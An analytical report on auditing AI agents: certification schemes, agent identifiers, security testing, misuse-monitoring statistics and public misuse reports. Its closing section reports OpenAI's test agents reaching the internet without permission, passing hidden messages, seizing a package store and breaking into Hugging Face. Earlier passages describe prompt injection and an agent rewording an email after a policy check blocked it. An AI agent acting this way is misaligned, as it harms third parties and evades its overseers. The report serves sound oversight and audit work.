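Chan and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest developing audit methods that preserve privacy. They also suggest that the auditor test the running agent's behaviour, instead of reading its history, and link the results to its ID. For example, the auditor could send the agent some requests and see whether it does anything strange. But those requests would become part of the agent's history and might affect its later work. The auditor could test a copy, but under Chan and colleagues' definitions a copy that receives different messages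 is a different instance. The results should still be decent evidence about the original, since the copy would contain the same hidden instructions.

### Benefits and objections

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader case for certifying agents. Certificates might cover which tools an agent can use, how much it may do without approval, or whether it deletes confidential information after a task. People could then deal with strangers' agents more confidently. If enough people refused to deal with uncertified agents, developers would have a reason to build agents with the certified properties. Certification could also help after an incident. For example, if an auditor found that an attacker had hijacked an agent, that might be grounds for cancelling the agent's purchases.

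Web security gives the argument some support. Browsers warn users about sites that lack the certificates needed for secure (HTTPS) connections, and these connections became normal without a central authority enforcing them. But a basic HTTPS certificate confirms only that the applicant controls a web address, which is far easier to check than claims about an agent's behaviour.

Some of these properties may be impossible to check. Chan and colleagues doubt that anyone can now give useful bounds on whether an agent will ever violate a safety constraint, and a certificate that implied otherwise would create a false sense of security. Verifying other properties, such as whether an agent has ever interacted with a particular other agent, might require invasive methods. Searching for injections raises the same privacy problem as in the 2024 scenario.

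Certifiers may also be incompetent, or captured by the companies they certify. TRUSTe, later called TrustArc, sold privacy certifications to websites and claimed to verify their privacy policies, but often made no checks. Research by Edelman in 2009 found that certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones. Chan and colleagues, who cite this research, describe the result as adverse selection, meaning that the sites with the most to hide may have had the most reason to buy certification.

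The TRUSTe case gives strong reason to doubt that certification will improve behaviour. If bad agents can get certificates easily, people who refuse to deal with uncertified agents will shut out some honest ones and admit the bad ones. Chan and colleagues propose oversight of certifiers and transparency about their procedures. That would probably help, but customers would also have to trust the overseers. Where people can check an agent's output directly, for example by running tests on code it wrote, they may not need a certificate at all. Ines can't do this, because once the notes have left the firm it's too late to check.

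IDs also create risks. If logs of an agent's activity leak, attackers can work out which agents handle valuable information and which websites they visit, then plant malicious text on those sites. Criminals may steal IDs, and investigators who rely too heavily on IDs may accuse innocent users. People who run agents on their own computers could lose access to services. The 2024 paper therefore recommends only limited experiments, mainly where agents make financial transactions or contact people. It also suggests that services still accept agents without IDs, perhaps at a slower rate.

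### Agent identifiers in 2026

Agents have begun to carry identifiers, but most of these identify only a provider or platform. At the end of 2025, only one of the 30 agents in the Index, ChatGPT Agent, cryptographically signed its requests to websites. Otsuka and colleagues cite a survey in which 21.9 percent of organisations treated agents as having their own identities, while 45.6 percent ran them on shared access keys. An auditor would have had no identifier to link a finding to one of the agents that shared a key.

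The leading proposal for the web is *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, an IETF draft by Meunier and Major (2026). An agent's provider publishes its public keys at a web address. The agent signs each request with a matching private key and includes the address, so the website can fetch the public keys and check the signature. A valid signature proves that someone with one of the private keys signed the covered parts of the request. Meunier and Major state that it does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request.

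A signature may not even be tied to a single request, because it has to cover only the website's name, not the page or the content. With that minimum coverage, anyone who observes one signed request can reuse the signature for a different request to the same site until it expires, which is much like instance spoofing. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours and encourage providers to cover more of the request.

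Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects web traffic, already recognises what it calls signed agents. The platform that runs such an agent signs its requests, according to Cloudflare's *The age of agents*. If Ines's vendor used such a platform, her hijacked session and her colleague's clean one would have equally valid signatures. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) adds that an ordinary scripted program can use an authenticated agent identity, so the signature does not show that a language model is taking part.

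Otsuka and colleagues describe the general problem as authenticating the container and not the content. They discuss a proposal to bind the two more closely by building a hash of the model and its software version into the identity, so that any change to the model invalidates the identity. This would be an improvement, since it would tie a finding about a model to the model that is running. But it would not detect the attack on Ines, because a prompt injection changes neither the model nor the software.

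Some designs attach test results to an agent's identity. In an example from *AgentDID* (2026), an issuer signs an agent's score of 0.785 on AgentBench, a benchmark for agents, along with the benchmark's version and a hash of the test data. The example credential does not state which version of the agent's prompt and tools earned the score, so a reader would have to look for that in the linked report. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) instead uses one credential for who is acting and on what authority, and a separate profile for how reliable the agent is within stated bounds. It also notes that platforms issue identifiers in their own formats, which will make it harder to use certificates across platforms.

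Official bodies have not settled what an agent's identity should contain. In February 2026, the NCCoE, a US government cybersecurity centre, asked in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* whether identity data should be fixed or change with each task. It received about 650 responses and was still looking for baseline requirements when its staff spoke at an industry conference later that year, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. In November, a World Bank specialist rated existing systems strong at authenticating the person who approves an action but only partial at establishing whom an agent acts for. She said the means of confirming that a specific action is within an agent's authority were still "to be built", according to Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized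 to do*.

Meanwhile, businesses are making cruder choices about AI agents. United Airlines announced on 11 November that it would block unauthorised third-party agents, while Delta lets agents book through customers' accounts and holds the customers responsible.

Better identification would also expose users more. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, gives the example of a person who asks an agent to find a flight that suits their medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. Airline websites could learn far more from those instructions than from an ordinary visit, and an identifier that stays the same across sites would let them link the request to the person's other activities. A central register of agents has a similar flaw, because its operator can see each check. Indicio, a company that sells an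 alternative, makes this point in Biometric Update's *Indicio*, but it holds for any register that websites consult each time.

Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique that Otsuka and colleagues discuss, would let an agent prove that it has a valid certificate without revealing anything else, and would stop websites from linking its visits. On their own, they would not stop the certifier in Chan and colleagues' scenario from reading the user's whole session before the agent shows the certificate.

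## Finding and diagnosing security weaknesses

A certificate may show a buyer that somebody examined the right agent, but finding out what is wrong with the agent requires the audit report. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) certifies and insures AI agents. Its *Response to Consultation*, a July 2026 submission to the Financial Stability Board, lists what such a report might contain. One of its examples is an agent that tries to make an unauthorised refund.

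Suppose an online shop has a customer-service agent that may refund up to $200 without human approval. The auditor starts by listing the model and its version, the prompt, the tools, the data the agent can read, its credentials and the points where a person must approve something. This list can expose a weakness before anyone runs a test. For example, the agent's payment credential might also work for transfers to outside accounts, which the agent never needs to make.

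The threat model comes next. It lists who might attack the agent, by what route and with what result. For example, a customer might claim that a manager has approved a $2,000 refund, or hide instructions in an attached receipt. If nobody thought of the receipt as a route, the testers probably won't try it, so it's worth checking for missing routes before reading the results.

The testers then decide what counts as a pass, which here means that no customer gets more than $200 without approval, and try the attacks. Three of 200 attempts succeed, all by asking for several $150 refunds in one conversation. This pattern is much more useful than the 1.5 percent failure rate, because it shows that the limit applies to each refund and not to each customer. The fault is in the refund tool, so making the model more suspicious would be the wrong repair.

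Severity ratings help a company decide which weaknesses to fix first. They usually depend on how much harm an attacker could do, how easily, and whether the company could undo it. AIUC's standard, AIUC-1, lets each company define ratings to suit its own tolerance for risk, so one company may rate a weakness "medium" that another would rate "critical".

After the repair, the testers repeat the three successful attacks with some variations. They should also rerun tests the agent passed before, since a repair can break something else. If a report lists a fault as "remediated" but contains no retest, the reader knows that someone made a change but not whether it fixed the fault.

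### Using the report after an incident

In September, the shop discovers that it has lost $40,000 to false refunds. An investigator checks the June audit report to see whether the control that failed was in scope, whether the auditor tested it, and whether the test revealed a fault.

| The failed control in the June report | What the investigator can infer | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Out of scope | Nothing about whether it worked | Examine it from scratch, and find out who excluded it and why |
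| In scope but not tested | The control existed on paper | Test it now |
| Tested, with an exception | The shop knew about a weakness | Look for a repair and a retest, and compare the exception with the attack |
| Tested, no exception | The attack was new, the control has changed, or the test was weak | Compare the settings with June's and rerun the June test |

A known exception can be the wrong explanation for a theft, even if it seems likely. If the auditor found in June that customers could split refunds, but the payment records show single refunds of $900, the thieves used some other method.

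If the control passed in June, rerunning the old test is an easy way to narrow down the cause. If the agent now fails, something has probably changed since June. If it still passes, the thieves probably did something the testers never tried.

AIUC recommends that investigators reconstruct what an agent did from records of inputs, tool calls, permissions, approvals and results, and treat the model's own account of its reasoning as unverified. The reasoning a model displays may not reflect the steps it took, so an agent asked why it made a payment may give a plausible but false answer.

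AIUC would also like companies to use a common system for classifying incidents, including by the source of the failure: model, data, configuration, tool, identity or access, human oversight, third party, or malicious use. Shared categories would help an auditor find out which controls keep failing at similar companies and test those first, although a single incident can be hard to classify. The shop's loss could easily fit three of these categories.

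### AI bills of materials

An AI bill of materials is a record of the models, datasets, prompts, tools and software that an AI system relies on. New guidelines from CERT-In, India's cybersecurity agency, require companies that run AI systems in production to keep one, according to Hindustan Times' *Cert-In issues AI security audit guidelines, sets 4-tier risk framework*.

A record of each agent's software components is most useful when one of those components proves vulnerable. Suppose researchers announce that one version of a PDF-reading library runs code hidden in documents. A company with 40 agents and no records has to ask 40 teams whether they use the library, and some won't know because other software installed it. With good records, a single search might find six agents that use the library, two of which have the faulty version and read documents from strangers. The company can disconnect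 those two within the hour. Their audit reports may show whether anyone tested what an intruder could reach from the PDF reader.

Checking a record of an agent's components against known flaws works only if the record includes versions and somebody keeps it up to date. A match doesn't prove that an attacker can exploit the flaw, since the agent may never use the faulty part of the library. A company that rents a model can list the model's name and version, but usually not its training data or the software on the supplier's servers.

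A bill of materials helps less with weaknesses that arise from combining sound components, such as the weaknesses in Perplexity's Comet browser. An investigator can use it to find which agents have a certain combination, but somebody has to recognise that the combination is dangerous.

### India's audit guidelines

CERT-In released its 107-page *AI Security Auditing Guidelines* on 4 November 2026. The guidelines cover organisations that develop or deploy AI in India, as well as foreign companies that offer AI services to Indian users.

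The guidelines sort AI systems into four risk tiers by factors such as how much a system decides on its own, how sensitive its data is, how many people it affects and how easily someone could undo the harm. A company may assess a low-risk system itself. A moderate-risk system needs an annual audit by a firm on CERT-In's approved list. High-risk and critical systems also need independent audits by firms on that list. Critical systems must have continuous monitoring and an annual red-team exercise, in which testers play the attackers. Agents get extra checks for prompt injection and tool misuse.

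If auditors find two or more critical problems, or give an unsatisfactory opinion, the company needs a fresh audit within three months. A single critical problem doesn't trigger one unless it also leads to an unsatisfactory opinion. This seems lenient, because an attacker needs only one weakness to get in.

The guidelines also extend CERT-In's existing rules to AI incidents. Companies must report these incidents within six hours and keep logs for 180 days. The log period is about the same as the EU AI Act's six-month minimum, and under either rule an auditor who comes once a year may find that older logs have been deleted.

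It is unclear whether anyone has to comply with CERT-In's guidelines. CERT-In says that small firms are not exempt from the rules for high-risk and critical systems, but Hindustan Times found no legal basis, start date or penalty in the document. For now, the guidelines may matter mainly as a list of demands that customers and regulators can make. CERT-In names one such regulator, the Reserve Bank of India, as an intended user.

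### AIUC-1

AIUC launched AIUC-1 in 2025. The standard covers particular agents, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 covers how a company manages its work with AI. The 15 July 2026 release of AIUC-1 has 51 active requirements in six domains.

| Domain | Requirements | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Limit the agent's access to data; keep customers' data apart |
| Security | 10 | Detect prompt injection; prevent actions beyond the agent's authority |
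| Safety | 12 | Test before deployment; prevent harmful or out-of-scope output |
| Reliability | 4 | Prevent invented answers; restrict unsafe tool calls |
| Accountability | 15 | Log activity; name who approves changes; plan for failures |
| Society | 2 | Prevent misuse for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm |

Each requirement lists controls that a company should have, and most also list optional ones. Which requirements apply depends on what the agent can do and where the company uses it. For example, the older version reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Log model activity* makes logging mandatory for every kind of agent.

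Several protections that a buyer might expect are optional in AIUC's standard, including tamper-evident logs, human approval of sensitive tool use, alerts that send high-risk output to a person for review, and a way for users to pause, stop or redirect the agent. Because human approval is optional, a certified contract-review agent could email documents without asking anyone. AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that staff should be able to pause an agent and that someone should test whether this works, but its own standard doesn't require a stop button for users. A company's plan for security breaches may still include a way to freeze the system.

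Testing is probably the most useful part of the AIUC-1 standard for finding weaknesses. Six requirements call for tests, at least every three months, of attacks on the agent, harmful output, out-of-scope output, other risks specific to the agent, invented answers and tool calls. The attack tests include prompt injections, malicious tool calls and jailbreaks (prompts meant to make a model ignore its restrictions). The company should then assign each fault an owner and a deadline based on its severity, and track the repair. Schellman (2026), the first firm authorised to audit against AIUC-1, says there are thousands of attack scenarios, derived from real incidents.

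The society domain is much weaker. Its main evidence is test results from the underlying model's developer, so a vendor can meet both requirements without anyone testing the vendor's own agent for these kinds of misuse.

Certification takes most organisations four to eight weeks, according to Schellman, and starts with choosing which agents to assess. AIUC helps the vendor look for gaps and runs the technical tests. Sensiba (2026), another accredited firm, says that its role as auditor is to review production code, configuration and logs. The vendor fixes the weaknesses found in the tests, and the auditor sends a final report to AIUC, which issues the certificate. AIUC also accredits the auditors and sells insurance for certified agents, which creates conflicts of interest.

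Because the vendor repairs faults before certification, the certificate doesn't show what the testers found at first. A buyer who sees the report may learn that the agent leaked data in the first round of tests and that the vendor fixed this with a filter. If the agent leaks data again, the buyer could start by checking that filter.

The auditor's evidence varies in strength. For logging, myctrl.tools lists screenshots of code, settings or sample entries as typical evidence, but a screenshot only shows that a setting existed on the day it was taken. The attack tests are stronger evidence because the tester can observe what the agent does.

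The auditor repeats the audit every year, and AIUC retests the agent every quarter between audits. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, writes that the certificate reflects only the annual audit and advises buyers to ask for the latest test results. A buyer who relies on a January certificate in November could miss the results of three rounds of tests. AIUC also updates the standard every quarter, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, so two current certificates may be based on different requirements.

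The vendor decides which agent to certify. For example, KPMG's certificate covers aIQ Capture, an agent that interviews the firm's staff by voice to collect their expertise, and is not evidence about any other agent KPMG runs. Schellman says that companies with several agents typically start with the riskiest. This is good practice, but a vendor that mainly wants a badge has a reason to start with the safest. The vendor also has discretion over which tools, data flows and uses to include, because AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent". Zeltser warns that if the scope is just "the agent", without such details, the certificate usually won't cover what the buyer uses.

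In October 2026, AICPA, the accountants' institute behind SOC 2, partnered with AIUC. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the two organisations call their new certification the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. The certification combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, according to *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026). The combination is sensible because SOC 2 covers the provider's general controls and AIUC-1 covers how an agent behaves. A buyer should still check that both parts cover the service and agent they will use.

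### The assessment of FIOR's gateway

The British company FIOR sells a gateway that sits between AI agents and a customer's systems. The gateway checks each agent's identity and permissions and blocks unauthorised actions. The security firm NCC Group assessed the gateway under a scheme run by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. According to FIOR, NCC Group evaluated 72 security claims.

Assessors in this scheme review the vendor's evidence and grade each claim as met, unmet, in doubt or resting on an assumption. Biometric Update's *FIOR AI agent gateway receives UK cyber resilience assessment* reports one claim in doubt and none unmet or resting on an assumption. The assessors were not satisfied FIOR had shown that people with disabilities could securely install, use and maintain the product.

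That is a strong result, but it covers less than most buyers would want to know. The scheme tests whether a product can protect itself, not whether every advertised security function works or whether the product stops every kind of harmful behaviour by agents. A law firm that bought the gateway to stop an agent from emailing the firm's negotiating notes would need other evidence that the gateway does so.

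FIOR says that no information leaves the customer's organisation, but the assessment report documents outgoing connections to a system that FIOR hosts and doesn't specify what data they carry. NCC Group did not grade this as a problem, and there may be a harmless explanation, such as licence checks. It may still be the most useful detail for a buyer, and a buyer who reads only the count of 72 claims would not know to ask about it.

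The findings apply only to version 26.2, which FIOR released on 12 November 2026, three days after the date on the report. Later versions need a new assessment. The result is not a certification under the scheme, although the product may carry a "Cyber Resilience Assessed" label.

### 617 findings in six open-source projects

Nian and colleagues report using Agent Audit, a scanner from their own research group, to scan six open-source agent projects, including the coding agents OpenHands and SWE-agent. The scanner produced 617 findings and rated 269 of them (44 percent) as critical. About 64 percent of the findings concerned tools that accept unchecked input from a language model.

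Agent Audit performs static analysis, meaning it examines code and settings without running the program. One of its methods is to follow data from a source an attacker might influence, such as a model's output, to an operation that could do damage, such as running a command. If it detects no check in between, it reports a finding.

A finding of this kind is a reason to look more closely, but it does not confirm a vulnerability. The program may never run that code, or an attacker may be unable to influence the input. The developers may have put the check in another component, or run the whole agent in a sealed environment where a malicious command could do little harm. Running commands is also part of a coding agent's job, so a missing check there may be deliberate. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that static findings do not prove a violation will occur when the agent runs.

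A "critical" rating describes how bad a flaw would be if it were real, not how likely it is to be real. The scanner rates that likelihood separately as confidence, and it put only 134 of the 617 findings in its highest confidence tier. A developer with limited time should probably start with findings that are both critical and high-confidence, and try to exploit each one in a test environment.

Nian and colleagues call the scan a conservative lower bound on the security gaps in public agent code, which seems too strong. A static scanner misses some flaws but also flags harmless code, so its count could be too low or too high, and nobody can tell which without checking a sample of the findings by hand. The scan is much better evidence for the weaker claim that some widely known agent projects let model output reach powerful tools without an obvious check.

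*Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) proposes a way to sort such findings. Developers would record what an agent does during typical tasks, including its tool calls, the files it opens and the network addresses it contacts, then use these records to filter or rank the scanner's results. This should help developers set priorities, but an attacker may pick a path that typical tasks never use.

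Static scanning requires few resources, and developers can do it before an agent handles live data. *Agent Audit* (2026) notes that its scanner can catch exposed credentials and unsafe configurations before deployment, which tools that filter live requests cannot do.

### What a clean test shows

A static scan can report a flaw that doesn't exist, while an agent can pass every attack test and still be vulnerable. If a tester tries 48 attacks and none succeeds, the result shows only that those 48 attacks failed on that version with those settings.

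Aegis, a firewall from Nian and colleagues, checks each of an agent's tool calls before the call runs. It blocked all 48 attacks in a test set. Suppose, generously, that those attacks were a random sample of the ones Aegis will face, and that each has the same independent chance of getting through. If that chance were 1 percent, Aegis would still block all 48 about 62 percent of the time (0.99^48 ≈ 0.62). At the usual 95 percent confidence level, the result is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6 percent. An attacker with a 1 percent chance per attempt would almost certainly get through at least once in 500 attempts.

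More tests would lower that limit, to about 0.1 percent for 3,000 random attacks with no failures. But the calculation assumes random sampling, and a larger test set doesn't make that assumption true. Testers mostly use known attacks, as AIUC does when it derives scenarios from past incidents, while real attackers look for new ones and adjust their methods when an attempt fails. A small test by skilled people who adapt to the agent's defences may therefore be better evidence than thousands of fixed prompts.

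Clean results also need to be reported with the share of harmless calls blocked, because a firewall that blocked everything would stop every attack. Aegis wrongly blocked six of 500 harmless tool calls (1.2 percent), so it did not pass simply by blocking everything.

Aisha Tahirkheli of KPMG called the firm's own certificate "evidence of rigor" that does not eliminate risks, according to CFO Dive.

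### From finding flaws to fixing them

A confirmed flaw remains a security risk until someone fixes it. A scanner such as Agent Audit can produce hundreds of findings with little effort, but for each one a maintainer has to confirm the flaw, write a fix, check that it breaks nothing and release a new version, which users then have to install. Using an AI system to find more flaws doesn't speed up any of these steps, and it can slow them down by giving the same few maintainers more reports to read.

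Auditors can report a weakness but usually can't change the client's system. A report with 60 findings may reflect a careless company or a thorough auditor. To judge whether the system has become safer, a reader needs to know how many findings are still open, how severe they are, how long they have been open and how many repairs passed a retest.

Vendors have a legitimate reason to be careful with information about open flaws, because attackers could use it. Under AIUC-1, companies should restrict access to their attack-test records. A vendor can still tell a buyer the number, severity and age of its open findings without describing how to exploit them.

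## Detecting misuse and following usage trends

An AI system with no open security flaws can still help a fraudster write convincing emails. The developer may notice, because it runs the model and can see what people ask it to do. An auditor's job is to test whether the developer's monitoring works and whether outsiders can rely on the figures it publishes.

Brundage and colleagues list intentional misuse among the four kinds of risk that audits of leading AI developers should cover. They also want auditors to define their own measures instead of only confirming the ones a company picks. For example, a company could truthfully report banning 5,000 accounts for misuse even if its monitoring missed 50,000 others.

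### From log entry to published figure

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has a team that investigates misuse. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the team finds suspicious activity through detection tools, enforcement staff, outside partners and public sources. It works out what the person behind the activity was doing and, where the evidence allows, who they were, and then bans the accounts.

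Other developers probably monitor usage in much the same way, and an auditor can test each step. Logs record each session, and a classifier (software that scores sessions for signs of abuse) flags some of them. People review the flagged sessions, and the company acts on confirmed cases and publishes a few cases or totals.

| Link | What can go wrong | What an auditor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | Some product's sessions never reach the log | Compare the number of logged sessions with billing records |
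| Classifier | It misses abuse or flags harmless work | Plant sessions with known content and count the errors |
| Human review | Reviewers rush, disagree or fall behind | Have other experts judge a sample of closed cases without seeing the first verdict |
| Enforcement | A confirmed abuser keeps access or comes back | Trace confirmed cases to the date of the ban and look for new accounts |
| Public report | The total or the choice of cases misleads | Recalculate the figures from the case files |

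Billing records provide an independent check on the logs because the monitoring team doesn't write them. But a log can include every action and still lack the detail reviewers need. Nian and colleagues separate coverage (whether an action appears at all) from fidelity (whether enough detail survives to reconstruct it). A log that lists each database query without its contents has good coverage and poor fidelity. They also give the example of an agent that tries to send an email, is stopped by a policy check, and then sends a reworded version. If the log contains only the second email, a reviewer can't see the blocked attempt, which was the best sign that something was wrong.

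Logs can also point to the wrong user. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole a company's access key for an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A monitor that sorted sessions by key would have attributed the attacks to the victim. IDs that link sessions would help only if the thieves couldn't steal those too.

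Detection speed is worth testing separately. Nian and colleagues call the time from a violation to its discovery "audit detection latency", and an auditor can calculate it for every confirmed case. In one intrusion that Anthropic investigated, the attacker went from a single stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours, so staff who reviewed flags once a day would probably have been too late.

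### Why most flags can be false

Suppose a developer handles one million sessions in a month, of which 100 are abusive. Its classifier catches 95 percent of abusive sessions and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless ones, so it flags 95 abusive sessions and about 1,000 harmless ones. Fewer than 9 percent of the flagged sessions are abusive, even though the classifier is right about 99.9 percent of harmless sessions.

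If the company banned everyone whose session was flagged, it would ban about ten innocent users for each abuser. It needs people to check the flags, which takes about 180 hours a month at ten minutes each. The reviewers will make mistakes too. If they confirm 90 percent of the real cases and 2 percent of the false ones, the company bans about 106 users, about 20 of them wrongly, and 14 or 15 abusers keep their access.

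A vendor's statement that its classifier "catches 95 percent of abuse" leaves out the false alarm rate, which matters most to the reviewers. If 100 out of a million sessions are abusive, raising the catch rate from 95 to 100 percent would find five more of them. Cutting the false alarm rate from 0.1 to 0.01 percent would remove about 900 false flags, and nearly half of the remaining flags would be real abuse.

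Measuring such a low false alarm rate takes many harmless sessions. A classifier with a rate of 0.1 percent has about a 61 percent chance of raising no false alarms in a test of 500 harmless sessions. An auditor could then truthfully report "no false alarms" even though reviewers might face a thousand of them every month.

### Looking for abuse in a random sample

An auditor who doesn't trust the classifier could read randomly chosen sessions. If the auditor reads 3,000 and finds no abuse, the abuse rate could still be near 0.1 percent, as with a clean attack test of the same size. At that rate, about 1,000 of the million sessions would be abusive.

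Random samples are good for ruling out common abuse but nearly useless for rare abuse. If an auditor reads 3,000 sessions sampled from a million and finds no abuse, the 95 percent upper limit on the abuse rate is about 0.1 percent, or 1,000 sessions. If 100 of the million sessions were abusive, the auditor would find none of them about 74 percent of the time. Lowering the limit to 0.01 percent would require someone to read 30,000 private conversations and find no abuse in any of them.

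The calculation also assumes that the reader recognises abuse, which is doubtful. A request to reverse-engineer a camera's software looks the same whether a hobbyist or a spy sends it, and a careful criminal can split a job into pieces that each look innocent.

An auditor can measure the catch rate with less work by planting abusive sessions. If the auditor plants 200 and the classifier flags 190, its true catch rate for that kind of abuse is probably between 91 and 97 percent. The monitoring staff shouldn't know which sessions are planted, or they may treat them with unusual care. The auditor learns little from this test about kinds of abuse they didn't think to plant. To look for those, the auditor can read extra sessions that scored just below the threshold for a flag, where misses are likely to be more common than in a random sample.

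### When flags double

Suppose a developer reports that misuse flags rose from 400 in one half-year to 800 in the next. Assume for simplicity that none were false alarms.

| | First half-year | Second half-year |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 1.0 million | 1.6 million |
| Flags | 400 | 800 |
| Share of abusive sessions detected | 50% | 80% |
| Abusive sessions (flags divided by share detected) | 800 | 1,000 |
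| Abusive sessions as a share of all sessions | 0.08% | 0.0625% |

The number of abusive sessions rose by only 25 percent and the rate of abuse fell by more than a fifth, but a newspaper could report that misuse had doubled. Dividing the flags by the number of sessions is also misleading, because that figure rises from 0.04 to 0.05 percent even though the rate of abuse fell. Readers need to know how much the detector improved to interpret either figure correctly.

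For its trends to be comparable, a report has to disclose several things about each period:

- the number of sessions, and which products they came from
- what it counts (sessions, accounts or groups of accounts), and whether a request that the model refused counts as misuse
- the version of the usage policy, since a new prohibition creates new violations
- the detector's catch rate and false alarm rate, and how somebody measured them
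- how many flags nobody had reviewed when the period closed

The catch rate is the hardest of these to provide. Nobody has a list of all the abuse, so the company has to estimate it from planted sessions. The rate can also fall while the detector stays the same. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents watched for security products that detected its malware, then rebuilt the malware until the products no longer detected it. Abusers can likewise adjust their activity until a developer's classifier misses it.

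Running the old and new detectors on the same sessions is a fairly easy way to separate the effect of a better detector from an increase in abuse. In the example, the old detector flagged 400 sessions in the first half-year, and the new one would have flagged 640. Only the rise from 640 to 800 reflects more abuse. A company may not want to publish its catch rate, because abusers could learn from it, but it can give the comparison to an auditor, who then states publicly whether the trend holds.

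### What Anthropic and OpenAI publish

Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas that include cyberattacks, fraud, surveillance and biological misuse. It gives many technical details, such as the name of a Russian group's malware and how the group used hotel WiFi to reach its targets. Other companies can use these details to look for the same methods on their own systems.

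The report is much weaker evidence about how common misuse is. Anthropic says the cases "aren't typical misuse" and chose them because they were notable and novel. The report also describes trends, including AI acting more autonomously in cyber operations. That may well be true, but cases picked for novelty will tend to look more advanced than the previous batch even if ordinary misuse hasn't changed.

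Only one of the misuse cases, an instance of illicit copying, involved Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models. Anthropic says Mythos's safeguards greatly reduce its ability to do harmful cyber tasks. But it doesn't give the number of sessions or the share of misuse it detects, so outsiders can't tell how much of the low case count is due to safeguards and how much to fewer sessions or missed abuse.

Anthropic has published a count for one area, cyber misuse. In a separate analysis, it examined 832 accounts that it had banned for such misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It found these accounts through automated safeguards and its own investigations. The analysis doesn't give the total number of accounts for comparison. Anthropic also used the analysis to update its classifiers and widen its detection, so a higher count the following year could reflect better detection rather than more misuse.

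OpenAI mostly publishes case studies too. Its *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two groups of accounts, probably from China, that used ChatGPT to write posts about data centres and tariffs. It doesn't give the number of accounts or a rate of misuse. Outsiders can check some of it because the posts were public on X, but only OpenAI can link them to particular ChatGPT accounts.

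OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, covers a Russian operation built around a fake think tank and an Iranian one that used invented journalists. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* points out that OpenAI again did not disclose how many accounts were involved. The Russian operators had asked ChatGPT to find events in other countries that they could take credit for. An investigator who trusted their internal reports would have overestimated what they achieved. OpenAI looked for corroboration but could not find it for every claim.

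The totals that OpenAI does publish are hard to interpret. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts more than 40 networks disrupted since February 2024, but a running total can only go up, and networks can vary widely in size. In November 2026, OpenAI said that it acts every week against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts involved in campaigns to copy its models, according to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026). Anthropic's figure of 832 accounts in a year is far smaller, but the two figures cover different offences, so comparing them doesn't show which company has more misuse.

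Even a perfect count of misuse at one developer would miss misuse elsewhere. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that abusers seldom use only one platform and sometimes use several AI models for different parts of an operation. If misuse falls at one developer, the abusers may have moved to a competitor or to a model they run on their own computers, where no developer sees them.

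Both companies also study ordinary use without having staff read the conversations. Anthropic's tool, Clio, uses a model to summarise conversations, groups similar ones and shows analysts only groups above a minimum size. OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT use relied on automated classifiers to sort messages from consumer accounts. Such studies can supply some of the totals that the misuse reports lack. But Clio's minimum group size, which protects users' privacy, also hides rare abuse, so 100 abusive sessions from three accounts might never appear as a group. Outsiders can't repeat the sorting, but an auditor could test it by feeding in invented conversations on known topics and checking how they are sorted.

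### The attack on Hugging Face

Developers must also detect when their own AI systems do damage that nobody asked for. Brundage and colleagues treat this as a separate risk from misuse, but developers detect it through much the same logs, alerts and reviews. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym. In this benchmark, an agent has to exploit a given software flaw and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it succeeded.

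OpenAI's technical report shows that the company had warning signs well before the attack. In late May, according to OpenAI, an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. Responders traced a 27 June alert from a monitoring tool to agents passing messages through Artifactory, a store of software packages, and the on-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop. On 5 July another alert led responders to find that somebody had gained administrator control of the store. They took it offline and blocked the routes they knew about, and the tests resumed on 7 July.

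The next day the agents started a new message board. They broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't notice anything until an alert on 19 July.

The failure came after detection, when people looked at the June alert and let the test continue. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the message board. An auditor who had tested only whether the detector raised alerts might have given it a good mark. This is a strong argument for auditing closed cases, especially those that reviewers judged harmless.

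The two companies identified the culprit by comparing records. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because its investigators had found that they were stolen. Hugging Face's investigation also turned up the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account. Either company would have found it much harder to make the connection from its own logs alone.

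In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) then tried to work out what the agents had done and why. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both of which study AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment except free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000.

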